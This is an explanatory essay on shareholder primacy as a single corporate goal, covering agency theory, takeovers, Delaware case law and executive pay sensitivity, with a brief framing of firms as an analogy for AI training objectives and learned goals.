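# Shareholder value as a single goal imposed on firms, how far firms took it up, and what this shows about training objectives for AI

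## What single goal were firms given, and by whom?

Shareholder value is the wealth a company produces for its shareholders through its share price and the cash it pays them. Shareholder primacy is the view that managers should put shareholders ahead of the company's other stakeholders, meaning the employees, customers, suppliers, lenders and communities who affect the company or are affected by it. From the 1970s onward, economists, investors and corporate boards pressed this view on large companies, especially in the United States. They meant it to be the single goal managers would follow whenever interests conflicted.

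The idea that firms should serve their shareholders is older than the campaign for it. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against Henry Ford in a suit by minority shareholders, writing that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. Lawyers still dispute how much legal force that remark has. The 1970s and 1980s added a theory of why managers fell short of this goal, and a group of outsiders with the money and votes to do something about it.

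### Owners without control

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, will not watch over it as carefully as partners watch over their own. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means restated the complaint in its modern form in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They observed that shares in the largest American companies were spread across so many hands that no dominant owner remained, and control had become separated from ownership. *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931) had already sorted the 200 largest corporations by type of control, from complete ownership, through majority and minority holdings, to control by management itself. Later research has found a more mixed picture. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) surveys the historical literature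 and concludes that ownership patterns varied a good deal, but that the separation is still a fair starting point for thinking about American companies.

In the 1950s and 1960s managers had wide freedom because American firms faced little foreign competition and regulation shielded some industries from price competition. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), by the finance professor René Stulz, attributes this freedom partly to strict antitrust enforcement, which stopped firms from buying their rivals. Firms that wanted to grow often bought companies in unrelated lines of business instead, and so became conglomerates. According to the sociologists Jung and Dobbin in *Agency Theory as Prophecy* (2016), people at the time trusted managers' expertise and considered growth through acquisition the mark of a good firm. Executives moved the profits of declining industries into rising ones.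 Boards rarely interfered, and around 1980 most directors still saw their role as largely ceremonial.

American firms then faced the oil crisis, high inflation, a collapsing stock market and Japanese competition in cars and electronics. By the late 1970s it was easy to believe that something was wrong with the way they were run, and economists already had an explanation.

### Friedman's essay and the theory of agency costs

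The Chicago economist Milton Friedman had made the moral case in the *New York Times* at the start of the decade. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) called the executive an agent of the company's owners, who is responsible primarily to them. In his view, an executive who holds down prices to help fight inflation, or who cuts pollution by more than the law or the company's interest requires, is spending other people's money on causes of his own. Strictly, the goal is whatever the owners want, and Friedman allowed that the founders of a hospital or a school would want services rather than profit. But he assumed that the owners of an ordinary business want profit, within the rules of open competition and without fraud. He also saw a practical merit in this, because although a manager's work may be hard to judge, "at least the criterion of performance is straightforward".

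Friedman's essay was about what managers owe. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976), two economists at the University of Rochester, explained why managers might not deliver it and what the shortfall costs. They started from a general relationship in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to carry out a task and gives the agent some power to decide. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal.

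This example uses invented figures to illustrate Jensen and Meckling's reasoning. A woman owns and runs a company, and she would like a grander office. The refit would cost the company $100,000 and is worth $60,000 to her. As sole owner she would bear the full cost, so she leaves the office alone. If she sells half the shares and stays on as manager, her part of the cost falls to $50,000, and she orders the refit. The effect begins with the first shares sold. In Jensen and Meckling's illustration, an owner who keeps 95 percent of the stock already counts each dollar of such spending as 95 cents.

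The new shareholders might respond by spending $10,000 on an accountant to go through the firm's expenses, which is a monitoring cost. The manager might spend $5,000 of her own on an audit to reassure them, which is a bonding cost. She will probably still overspend, say by $20,000 on fittings she would never have bought as sole owner, and the resulting fall in the firm's value is the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of these three, here $35,000.

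In the model, the owner bears the loss rather than the outside investors, because buyers foresee how she will behave. If nobody can monitor her, they will expect the refit and pay for half of a company worth $9.9 million, leaving her with $4.95 million in cash and $4.95 million in shares. More generally, if she keeps a fraction α of the shares and the firm is worth V′ once her behaviour has changed, her wealth after the sale is (1 − α)V′ + αV′ = V′, so the entire loss of value falls on her. Here she is $100,000 poorer but has an office worth $60,000 to her, a net loss of $40,000. With the accountant in place, she is at most $35,000 worse off. This is why, on Jensen and Meckling's theory, firms voluntarily accept audits and restrictions from lenders.

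Jensen and Meckling thought the most important conflict was probably over effort, rather than spending on things like office furniture. A manager with a small stake has less reason to work at finding new ventures or learning a new technology, and the firm may be worth far less as a result. Their 1976 model deals with a founder who sells shares. Stulz notes that it leaves out the large firm whose managers own very little and whose shareholders are scattered, which is the kind of company Berle and Means had described. Jensen and Eugene Fama took up that case in 1983 and put the board of directors at the top of the system for checking managers' decisions.

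Jensen and Meckling's paper is an odd founding text for a campaign to give firms a goal. They set out to explain how firms are financed, and they called it "seriously misleading" to ask what a firm's objective ought to be. They argued that a firm is a legal fiction, a set of contracts through which people with conflicting aims reach some kind of balance. They thought we should be as wary of asking what a company intends as we are of asking what the wheat market intends.

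There is also some dispute about which goal the theory implies. In *What Stakeholder Capitalism Can Learn from Jensen and Meckling*, the finance professor Edmans (2021) points out that Jensen and Meckling's paper defines agency costs by the principal's welfare and never mentions the share price. Their paper also does not analyse executive pay, and it spends a whole section on the dangers of debt. Edmans is right about the definition, and right that many critics attack claims the paper does not make. But he also counts shareholders' concern for the climate or social justice as part of the principal's welfare. That does not fit easily with the formal model, which assumes that outside owners care about the firm only through its effect on their wealth or cash flows. In the model, only the manager has tastes beyond money. So it is easy to see why readers took shareholder wealth to be the goal.

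According to Jung and Dobbin, Jensen and Meckling claimed to describe the existing world but in fact described a utopia, and their readers treated the description as a blueprint.

### How outsiders pressed the goal on firms

The most forceful way to impose this goal on managers was the hostile takeover, in which a bidder buys control of a company from its shareholders over the managers' objections. In the early 1980s a number of investors, soon known as raiders, looked for companies whose assets might be worth more under someone else's control. Jensen became their best-known academic defender. He argued in 1984 that shareholders of target companies gained about 30 percent on average, and he took gains of that size as a sign of how badly the old managers had used the assets. That inference is open to challenge because, as Stulz recounts, some bidders destroyed much of their own shareholders'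 wealth, and critics suspected that part of the gain came from employees and other stakeholders. But Stulz reads the evidence as showing that bidder and target, taken together, usually gained.

Debt put similar pressure on managers. Jensen's 1986 paper on free cash flow described oil companies that had plenty of cash but few good wells to drill, and that spent the money on unrelated businesses. A company with heavy interest payments has no such spare cash. In a leveraged buyout, investors buy a company largely with borrowed money, which imposes this discipline and also leaves the managers with a bigger share of the equity. By 1990 takeovers were putting less pressure on managers. States had passed laws to protect local firms, and Drexel Burnham Lambert, the investment bank behind much of the financing, had collapsed.

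Institutional investors, the pension funds, mutual funds, banks and insurers that hold shares for other people, kept up the pressure by quieter means. Changes in pension law and deregulation brought them a great deal of money. In Jung and Dobbin's sample of 736 large American firms, they held an average of 30 percent of a firm's shares in 1980 and 70 percent in 2005. Public pension funds took the lead, especially California's CalPERS, which helped found the Council of Institutional Investors in 1985. The Council campaigned for stronger boards and against defences that shielded managers from takeover. The number of shareholder resolutions backed by institutional investors tripled between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s.

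The funds wanted outside directors, people not employed by the company, who would be freer to challenge its chief executive. Outsiders held 66 percent of board seats in the sample in 1980 and 83 percent in 2005. But many of them were former employees or heirs of the founder, and in 1996, when better data became available, fewer than 60 percent of directors were independent in any strong sense. Reformers also wanted share-based pay, so that executives would gain and lose along with shareholders. Many executives fought stock options at first, though the options later made them rich.

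Securities analysts, who study companies and publish forecasts of their profits, also helped enforce the goal. In 1976 Jensen and Meckling had given them the role of supplying the information that scattered investors would use to reward good managers and punish bad ones. By the late 1990s the forecast had become a target in its own right, and executives talked of "making the quarter". A company such as Amazon could lose money and still see its share price soar because it had lost less than analysts expected. Jung and Dobbin point out that the people who enforced the goal on behalf of shareholders were agents too. Fund managers' annual bonuses, for example, rose and fell with the value of their portfolios, so a sudden drop in one large holding could hurt them even if the pensioners they served could wait it out.

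Stulz, in the most recent full assessment, credits Jensen with a great deal of this. *Theory of the Firm* had 137,380 citations on Google Scholar at his count, more than most recent Nobel laureates in economics have for their life's work. Jensen also wrote for the *Harvard Business Review*, ran a conference on takeovers that the raider Boone Pickens attended, and brought to Harvard Business School a course that he and Meckling had developed at Rochester. By Stulz's rough estimate, more than 5,000 students took it. Stulz writes as an admirer, and citations measure influence on scholars better than influence on firms. The raiders and the funds also had many reasons of their own, though they used Jensen's vocabulary. Stulz disputes the claim, made by some obituarists and journalists, that Jensen recanted in old age, and notes that in 2001 Jensen was still defending a single measure of success,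 the long-term value of the firm.

Shareholder value reached its high point as a doctrine in 1997, when the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, declared that the paramount duty of managers and directors is to stockholders. In 2009 Jack Welch, who had been closely identified with the doctrine as head of General Electric, called shareholder value "the dumbest idea in the world". In 2019 the Roundtable replaced its statement with a commitment to all stakeholders, though firms may not have changed their practice. The doctrine is still debated. Marjosola (2025), in *Legitimating Corporate Power*, tests the shareholder and stakeholder views against democratic theory and finds that both fail, while *Stakeholder Theory and the Challenge of Welfare Economics* still treats the shareholder view as dominant.

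### Stated, rewarded, decisive

A firm can take up a goal at three levels. It can state the goal, as in an annual report or the Roundtable's 1997 declaration. It can reward its people for serving the goal. And it can act on the goal, making choices it would not otherwise have made. Uptake here means the third level.

A firm can easily adopt the goal at one level and not at another. An oil company of the 1980s could have promised to serve its shareholders, paid its chief executive partly in stock, and still bought an unrelated business that left those shareholders poorer. The reward for serving shareholders may also be small. Jensen and Kevin Murphy found in 1990 that a chief executive's wealth changed by only $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholder wealth. Uptake is the hardest level to observe. When a new factory would please the shareholders, the managers and the town alike, we can't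 tell from its construction which goal the firm was following. The informative cases are those where the goals conflict, such as when a profitable firm in a shrinking industry must either return its cash to shareholders or find something to spend it on.

AI researchers face a related problem, because a system's learned goal may differ from its training objective. The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the system to raise or lower. A learned goal is an aim that the trained system pursues, as shown by its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying things out, the reward is the score its behaviour receives, and training uses that score to make similar behaviour more or less likely. Large companies interest these researchers because they are capable systems to which outsiders gave one nominal goal, under heavy pressure and for decades, and because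 they left a long public record of what they then did. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a firm consists of people who had goals of their own before anyone gave them this one.

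## Why should a firm have one objective rather than several?

In 1976 Jensen and Meckling called it misleading to ask what a firm's objective should be, but Jensen later answered that question in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2002), first published in almost the same form in another journal in 2001. He argued that a firm needs a single objective, and that this should be its long-run market value. He was criticizing stakeholder theory, which, as he read it, told managers to serve every group with an interest in the company but not how to choose when those interests conflict.

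### Profit against market share

The argument starts from a point of logic. Nobody can maximise two quantities at once if, beyond some point, more of one means less of the other. Jensen's example was a manager whose superiors tell her to maximise both profit and market share. With invented figures, her choice of price might look like this:

| Price | Market share | Annual profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20% | $50m |
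| $9 | 25% | $60m |
| $8 | 30% | $55m |
| $7 | 35% | $40m |
| $6 | 40% | $15m |

Cutting the price from $10 to $9 raises both profit and market share, so she can follow both instructions up to that point. Each cut below $9 gains five percentage points of market share but lowers profit. Her instructions therefore rule out $10 but don't determine which of the other four prices she should charge.

Her superiors also have no way to judge her. She can point to record profit at $9 or record market share at $6. The two choices differ by $45 million a year, and a manager who was lazy, mistaken or building an empire could use the same defence. Jensen complained that stakeholder theory gives managers this freedom to follow their own preferences with the company's money.

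His remedy was to state the trade-off in advance, as a function V = f(x, y, ...), where x and y are the things that matter and V is the overall score. Suppose the board decides that V = profit + w × share, where w is the value, in millions of dollars, of one percentage point of market share. If w is 2, the five prices score 90, 110, 115, 110 and 95, and the manager should charge $8. If w is below 1 she should charge $9, between 3 and 5 she should charge $7, and above 5 she should charge $6. Profit and share both still count, but she has only V to maximise. If she charges $6 when w is 2, the board can ask her why she scored 20 less than the best available price.

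Jensen made the same complaint about the balanced scorecard, a management system that tracks a company on several kinds of measure. He called it "a scorecard that gives no score" because it can easily contain two dozen measures with no stated trade-offs between them.

### Why firm value?

Nothing so far determines w. A board could set w at 6 because its members enjoy running the biggest company in the industry, or the board could replace market share with the number of jobs in the company's home town. Either way, the manager would have a single objective. Jensen therefore treated whether a firm should have a single objective and whether that objective should be firm value as two questions, and he needed a separate argument for the second.

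Jensen argued that social welfare is greatest when every firm maximises its total value. If a company buys its inputs at prices the sellers accept and sells its products at prices the customers accept, a rise in its value is a sign that it has turned resources into something people value more. On this view, market share matters only for the later profits it brings. The argument requires that there be no monopoly, because a monopolist can gain by producing less, and no externalities, meaning effects on outsiders that no price covers, such as smoke from a factory. Jensen thought governments should deal with both.

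Many people who could accept a single objective reject shareholder value as that objective. In *Shareholder Wealth Maximization and Social Welfare*, Jones and Felps (2013) apply a utilitarian standard and argue that the shareholder model may have suited an earlier era but no longer does. According to *Business ethics and moral theory*, most philosophers who work on business ethics deny that managers have a duty to maximise profit or total firm value.

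Firm value also differs from shareholder value because Jensen counted all the financial claims on a company, including its debt. Suppose a company is worth $110 million and owes $100 million, so its shares are worth $10 million. Its managers could take a gamble that would leave the company worth either $160 million or $40 million, with equal chances. The shareholders can't lose more than their shares, so they would end up with either $60 million or nothing, an average of $30 million. The lenders' claim would fall from $100 million to an average of $70 million, and the company's total value from $110 million to an average of $100 million. Managers who followed Jensen would therefore refuse a gamble that they would take if they served only the shareholders.

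Jensen qualified his proposal in other ways too. He accepted that managers can't locate the maximum in anything as complicated as a large company, and he asked only for "value seeking", which means looking for changes that raise value. He also thought that divisions and lower levels of a company should generally have some other score, consistent with its strategy. (People may then serve that score at the company's expense.)

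Jensen didn't expect firm value to inspire anyone. He regarded it as a scorecard for judging results afterwards. Employees also need a motive, such as a product they are proud of or a strategy they believe in, and he left it to a company's leaders to supply one.

### Choosing without a single score

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often "satisfice", meaning that they decide what would be good enough and stop searching when they find it, even if a better option might exist. The manager in the example might want at least $50 million in profit and 25 percent of the market. If she starts at a price of $10 and works downwards, she will stop at $9, the first price that meets both targets. She has pursued two goals without deciding how much of one she would give up for the other.

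Jensen and Meckling had already answered Simon in a footnote, where they said they thought readers had misunderstood him and that satisficing is maximisation once we count the costs of gathering information and making decisions. This is plausible when someone has one goal and stops looking because further search would cost more than it would bring. It doesn't explain the manager with two targets, since without a value for w there is no single benefit to weigh against the cost of searching. Jensen's better reply is that someone had to set her targets, and if she set them herself, she may have chosen easy ones.

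A board could also give the manager one thing to maximise and limit how she does it. If it requires at least 30 percent of the market and otherwise wants as much profit as possible, she will charge $8. Hsieh (2007), in *Maximization, Incomparability, and Managerial Choice*, replies to Jensen along these lines, arguing that managers can include constraints and priorities when they maximise market value. He also allows for "clumpy" values, which sort options into broad bands so that small differences within a band don't count.

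Jensen could say that this is still a single objective, and that the limit conceals a trade-off. Holding 30 percent of the market instead of 25 costs $5 million a year, so the board must think the extra five points are worth at least that much. This seems right for market share but is less convincing for moral limits. Rogge (2020), in *Bringing Corporate Governance Down to Earth*, imagines a multinational in a country where bonded labour is legal and customary. A manager who refuses to use it needn't have any price in mind at which she would agree.

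Jensen also claimed that purposeful behaviour requires a single-valued objective, which is not strictly true. A manager could always choose the safer of two plans and look at profit only when they are equally safe. She could rank every pair of plans consistently, but if safety and profit both vary continuously, no single numerical score could reproduce her ranking. In practice, few companies could be run this way, because they would spend everything they had on any further improvement in safety, however small. AI researchers have a related dispute about whether one numerical reward can express every goal.

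Rogge's main objection is that managers often can't maximise, because they can't rank all their options. He takes it from the economist Amartya Sen, who distinguishes culmination outcomes, the final results, from comprehensive outcomes, which also include how people brought those results about. A candidate who wants to win an election by fair means cares about a comprehensive outcome. Rogge thinks that shareholder value directs managers only to final results, whereas business decisions require judgement among concerns that have no common measure.

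Sen's distinction alone does little to weaken Jensen's argument, because Jensen could add fairness to the list of things V depends on. Incomplete rankings are more serious. But Sen also distinguished an optimal choice, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal one, which no alternative beats. If the manager has no view about how profit compares with market share, then $9, $8, $7 and $6 are all maximal and none is optimal. She can still reject $10 and reasonably choose any of the others. Hsieh (2007) also argues that a choice between options that can't be compared can be justified.

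This is a good answer for someone making her own decisions, but for an agent it brings back the problem of accountability, because the board can't criticise her for any of those four choices. Rogge replies that boards, shareholders, customers, regulators and the public will judge her decisions over time, and he proposes giving managers a dashboard of indicators. But these judges will disagree about how to weigh the indicators, and she can appeal to whichever judge likes what she did.

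Rogge also objects that "value seeking" is guesswork, and doubts it is any better than the messiness of stakeholder theory. It has some advantage because it defines success, even if managers must guess how to achieve it. A chess player likewise knows what counts as winning, though she can't calculate the best move. The advantage is smaller for a manager, because nobody observes a company's long-run value, only the market's current estimate of it.

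### Shareholders who want more than money

Friedman told executives to follow the owners' wishes, which he took to be mainly for profit. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree that shareholders' welfare is a suitable objective for many public companies but deny that it is the same as market value. Shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. Hart and Zingales ask why they would want the companies they own to ignore the concerns behind those purchases.

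Friedman's followers would say that a company should make money and let its shareholders spend it on good causes. This works for charity, but not when a company can prevent a harm more cheaply than its shareholders can undo it. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass killings might achieve more by having the company stop the sales than by spending their share of the profit on gun control.

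In their model, a company can use a dirty method that earns π_dirty and does damage d to outsiders, or a clean one that earns π_clean and does none. A shareholder who gives the damage a weight λ, between 0 and 1, votes for the clean method if

π_clean > π_dirty − λd.

In Hart and Zingales's example, a dirty method earns $150 and does $60 of damage, while a clean one earns $100. The shareholder votes for the clean method only if λ is above 5/6, so she must care about the damage almost as much as about the profit. If the damage were $200, any λ above 1/4 would be enough. If it were only $50, equal to the lost profit, even a λ of 1 would not make her prefer the clean method. Giving the company's money to charity is like this last case, and they think Friedman was right about it.

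In the model, the takeover gains that Jensen read as evidence of bad management could also come from a change that most shareholders might have voted against. Suppose the clean company is worth $100, and a raider offers $120 for it and announces that once in control he will buy out anyone who held on to their shares for $110. A small shareholder knows that her own decision will almost certainly not affect the result, so she sells, even if she would have voted for the clean method. The raider then switches to the dirty method, which raises the company's market value to $150. Hart and Zingales add that American court rulings and takeover defences have since made such bids much harder.

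Jensen's most obvious reply is that shareholder welfare is hard to observe, so managers could pass off their own preferences as the shareholders' ethics. Hart and Zingales call this a legitimate worry and propose letting shareholders vote on the broad outlines of policy. They defended shareholder welfare again in *The New Corporate Governance* (2022). By then, shareholders were pressing companies much harder on environmental and social issues.

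But votes may not produce a consistent objective. Three equal shareholders choosing among plans A, B and C could rank them ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Hart and Zingales accept that if shareholders' social preferences differ enough, market value might be the best objective in practice. Almost all shareholders want more money, even if they disagree about other things.

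### Does a firm have one goal?

Jensen makes a good case that anyone who delegates decisions and wants to judge the results should say beforehand, at least roughly, how to trade one aim against another. His case for using firm value as the measure is weaker, because it depends on competition, on someone outside the company dealing with the harms it causes, and on shareholders having no better way to agree.

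But this is an argument about what firms should do. It would be pointless to urge managers to adopt a single objective if their companies already had one. Successful companies act purposefully, but that doesn't show they have a single goal, since people can act purposefully by seeking results that are good enough or by observing limits.

A company's choices may not show what it is aiming for either. In the pricing example, a company that charges $8 might be maximising V with w at 2, or maximising profit while keeping 30 percent of the market. Or it might have lowered its price until it had 30 percent of the market and at least $50 million in profit, and then stopped looking for a better price.

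If a firm is as much like a market as Jensen and Meckling thought, it may not have a consistent ranking. Three executives could disagree in the same way as the three shareholders above, and other theorists have described firms as coalitions that pursue several goals at once. When the Business Roundtable adopted its stakeholder statement in 2019, its chairman, Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, said that it "more accurately reflects how our CEOs and their companies operate". Rogge takes this as a sign that managers do judge among distinct concerns. Dimon had an interest in making this claim, since a broader goal gives chief executives more freedom. His claim is also compatible with Jensen's argument, because a company can measure its success by firm value while the people who run it work for other things.

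## Did the law and executive pay make managers serve shareholders?

Shareholders can rely on a legal duty or on pay to make managers work for them. American courts have held for more than a century that directors must serve the shareholders, but judges rarely overrule a board for failing to do so. Pay changed more than the law did. After 1980 boards tied their chief executives' wealth much more closely to the share price, although economists disagree about how closely and whether boards did it to benefit shareholders.

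### A duty that judges seldom enforce

By 1916 the Ford Motor Company had a surplus of $60 million. Henry Ford, the majority shareholder, stopped paying special dividends and announced that he would spend the money on new plants while cutting the price of his cars. He said his ambition was to employ more men and spread the benefits of industry, and he told the other shareholders that their returns were not his main consideration. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10 percent of the company, sued. Ford correctly suspected that they were using their dividends to build a rival car company, so he may also have wanted to cut off their funding.

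In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919) the Michigan Supreme Court ordered an extra dividend of $19.3 million and said that a business corporation is run primarily for the profit of its stockholders. But it let Ford build his plants, observing that judges are not business experts. Courts now call this kind of deference the business judgment rule. They presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information, and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a plaintiff rebuts that presumption, courts uphold any decision with a rational link to the company's benefit. Directors with a personal stake in a deal lose this protection and may have to prove that the deal was entirely fair.

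Ford might have kept his money if he had said that cheaper cars would eventually bring larger profits. Ninety years later, the directors of craigslist, a website that runs most classified advertisements free, made a similar mistake. eBay owned about 28 percent of craigslist and had started a competing site. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who controlled craigslist, adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would dilute eBay's holding if it bought more shares. They said the pill would protect craigslist's culture of public service after their deaths. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware judge William Chandler struck down the pill and held that directors who have chosen the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders, though he did not order them to charge for more advertisements.

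Judges enforce the duty more strictly when a board sells the company. In 1985 Pantry Pride, controlled by the investor Ron Perelman, made a hostile bid of $47.50 a share for the cosmetics company Revlon. Revlon's board responded by buying back 10 million shares, paying mostly with notes, a form of debt. It then found a friendlier buyer, the private equity firm Forstmann Little. Pantry Pride raised its bid to $56.25 and said it would top any offer from Forstmann. The board still accepted $57.25 from Forstmann, on terms that hindered further bidding. It did so partly because Forstmann had promised to support the price of the notes, which had fallen.

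The Delaware Supreme Court held in 1986 that Revlon's directors had breached their duty of loyalty. Once they had decided to sell the company, they were "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders", and they could no longer favour the noteholders. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, later explained that a company that stays in business might help its lenders because it will want to borrow again, which would eventually benefit the shareholders. Revlon's board couldn't argue this, because it was selling the company for cash.

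A cash price is easy to compare with another cash price. A company that carries on has no such figure for its long-run value, so its directors can nearly always claim to be increasing it. In 2011 Chandler let the board of Airgas, a supplier of industrial gases, go on blocking a bid of $70 a share that many of its shareholders wanted to accept. He held that directors may pursue long-term value "even at the cost of immediate value maximization". (In 2015 another buyer agreed to pay $143 a share.)

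### Stout, Strine and two legal standards

Legal scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from these cases. Lynn Stout, then at UCLA, argued in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2007) that the law doesn't require boards to maximise shareholders' wealth. She held that the 1919 remark was not binding and that the business judgment rule leaves boards free to pursue other aims. Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware, wrote in *The Dangers of Denial* (2015) that, within the limits of their discretion, directors must make stockholders' welfare their sole end and may consider other groups only as a means to it. He also thought that denying this doesn't help workers and communities, because it hides the fact that only stockholders can vote directors out.

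The Delaware Court of Chancery's distinction between a standard of conduct and a standard of review resolves much of the disagreement. A standard of conduct describes what directors ought to do, and a standard of review is the test a judge uses to decide whether they did it. Under the business judgment rule, that test is very easy to pass.

Strine seems right about directors' duty to shareholders, and Stout is mostly right about how little it constrains boards. Suppose a board keeps open a factory that loses $5 million a year. The directors have breached their duty if the minutes record that closing it would be better for shareholders in both the short and long run, but that they feel they owe something to the town. If the minutes instead record that closing it would lose the company the goodwill of its customers and staff, a judge will almost certainly dismiss a shareholder's lawsuit, even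 though the board has made the same decision. A conscientious director may still obey a rule that nobody enforces, but that effect is hard to measure.

Heaton (2019), in *Corporate Governance and the Cult of Agency*, points out that courts have never adopted business schools' instruction to maximise a company's current value. He thinks Delaware's judges talk about the long term because they want companies to survive. He also denies that directors are the shareholders' agents, since American agency law excludes directors from its definition of an agent. Heaton is right about the legal definition, but Jensen and Meckling's theory doesn't depend on it, because they used the word "agent" more broadly.

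More than thirty states have passed constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, customers, suppliers and communities. Pennsylvania passed the first in 1983, and many other states followed during that decade's takeover battles, alongside laws that made hostile bids harder. The statutes generally do not require directors to consider these groups, and they give the groups no right to sue. They therefore do more to widen managers' discretion than to impose a rival goal. Delaware, where more than half of American public companies are incorporated, has no general constituency statute. Since 2013, however, it has let companies register as public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

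### Which shareholders?

Even a board that wants to serve its shareholders has to decide what those shareholders want. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued its directors over how the company made its profits. Most of Meta's shareholders are institutions that also own shares in many other companies. McRitchie argued that Meta raised its own profits by keeping people on its platforms at the expense of their health and of public debate, and that this harmed the wider economy on which those investors' other shares depend.

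Suppose, with invented figures, that a change to Facebook adds $10 billion to Meta's value and takes $15 billion off the value of all other companies. A pension fund that owns 0.1 percent of every company gains $10 million on Meta and loses $15 million elsewhere. Mark Zuckerberg, who owned 13.6 percent of Meta's stock and controlled a majority of its votes, would gain $1.36 billion and lose little elsewhere if most of his wealth is in Meta. The pension fund has a purely financial reason to vote against the change, whereas shareholders in Hart and Zingales's model vote against the more valuable plan because they care about the harm it does.

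Meta's directors, when sued, admitted that they ran the company to increase its own value and replied that the law required this. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, agreed and dismissed the case. He held that directors serve the stockholders as investors in that one company, and thought this so basic that earlier judges had never needed to state it. He relied partly on *Revlon*, in which the court had not let the board weigh what noteholders stood to gain or lose on their notes, even though some of them were very likely still shareholders.

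Laster also noted that founders and shareholders who want a company to serve diversified investors can write this into its charter. A commentator on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found the outcome unsurprising but worried that the opinion's broad wording cast doubt on whether an ordinary board may choose to consider such investors (*Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities*, 2024). In any case, directors have a legal duty to increase the value of one company, and a typical large shareholder could lose money when they fulfil it.

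The legal changes of 2025 mainly affected who can sue, and how easily. In March Delaware passed SB 21, which protects a controlling shareholder's deals with the company from close review if independent directors or the other shareholders approve them. Deals that take the company private need both approvals. The law also narrowed the range of internal documents that shareholders may demand. A shareholder with less than half the votes now counts as controlling only if they have the right to choose most of the board, or if they have at least a third of the votes and managerial power. In an earlier ruling about Elon Musk and Tesla, the court had considered more than the percentage of votes he held.

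Texas, which was competing for Delaware's companies, wrote the business judgment rule into its statutes in May 2025. It also let listed companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent, before suing on the company's behalf. At a company worth $100 billion, that could mean $3 billion of stock. By the autumn of 2026, the CLS Blue Sky Blog was linking to reports of Delaware judges interpreting the new definition of control and Texas courts working out what follows when a company moves its legal home there. Supporters of these laws wanted more predictable rules and fewer wasteful lawsuits. But the laws also make it harder for shareholders to invoke a duty that judges seldom enforced.

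### What $1,000 was worth to the chief executive

A board can also try to make its chief executive want what the shareholders want. *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (Jensen and Murphy, 1990) measured how far boards had succeeded. It used *Forbes* pay surveys from 1974 to 1986, which covered more than 2,000 chief executives of large American companies, to estimate how pay changed when shareholders' wealth rose or fell in that year and the year before. It also included changes in the value of the executives' own shares and options, and the income executives could expect to lose because poor results made dismissal more likely.

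Jensen and Murphy estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholder wealth. About $2.50 of this came from shares the executive already owned, 30 cents from pay, 30 cents from the risk of dismissal and 15 cents from options. After Jensen's death in 2024, Murphy described this pay-performance sensitivity as an "effective ownership share". The typical chief executive in their sample lost about a third of a cent for each dollar the firm wasted, compared with 95 cents for the founder in Jensen and Meckling's example.

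Suppose a chief executive is considering a project that would destroy $10 million of shareholders' wealth. With a sensitivity of $3.25 per $1,000, it would cost her $32,500. If the project would bring her prestige or comfort worth $100,000, she is $67,500 better off for going ahead. More generally, she gains whenever

B > (s / 1,000) × L,

where B is her private benefit, L is the shareholders' loss, and s is her sensitivity in dollars per $1,000. Here s must reach $10 before the project stops being worthwhile to her. In a survey of 430 large companies that Jensen and Murphy published separately, the middle half of chief executives had sensitivities between $1.24 and $8.13, so at least three-quarters of them would have gained from approving the project.

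Murphy recalls that he and Jensen thought politics a more plausible explanation for such weak incentives than any good reasons boards might have had. Members of Congress, unions and journalists objected to very high pay even though they had no stake in the company. Boards therefore held down the largest rewards, which limited how much pay could respond to success. Boards might also have had good reasons for weak incentives. A 1 percent stake in a $10 billion company costs $100 million, and an executive with most of her wealth in one company might become too cautious or demand much higher pay in return.

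Jensen and Murphy also wrote for executives and directors. *CEO Incentives* (Jensen and Murphy, 1990) argued that top executives at the end of the 1980s were only catching up with the pay levels of the 1930s, and that their total pay varied no more than that of ordinary employees. They thought the way boards paid executives mattered more than the amount.

### Dollars or percentages

Boards soon gave executives far more stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed today. Hall and Liebman (1997), in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, studied the largest American companies from 1980 to 1994 and counted yearly changes in the value of executives' stock and options as part of their compensation. The median chief executive's compensation was more than 50 percent higher, or $1.8 million higher, in a year when the share price performed at the 70th percentile than in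 a typical year. According to the NBER's summary of their research, *CEO Pay is Linked to Firm Performance Via Stock Options* (1998), a 1 percent rise in the company's value went with a 1.2 percent rise in compensation in 1980 and a 3.9 percent rise in 1994.

Hall and Liebman found that sensitivity had grown over the period by a factor of 2 to nearly 7, depending on the measure. If the $3.25 figure doubled to $6.50, the executive with the bad project would stand to lose $65,000 and would still go ahead. If it rose sevenfold to $22.75, she would stand to lose $227,500 and would refuse. So this large rise in share-based wealth may or may not have been enough to change her decision. Hall and Liebman claimed only that it was wrong to say pay and performance were unrelated, not that incentives had become strong enough.

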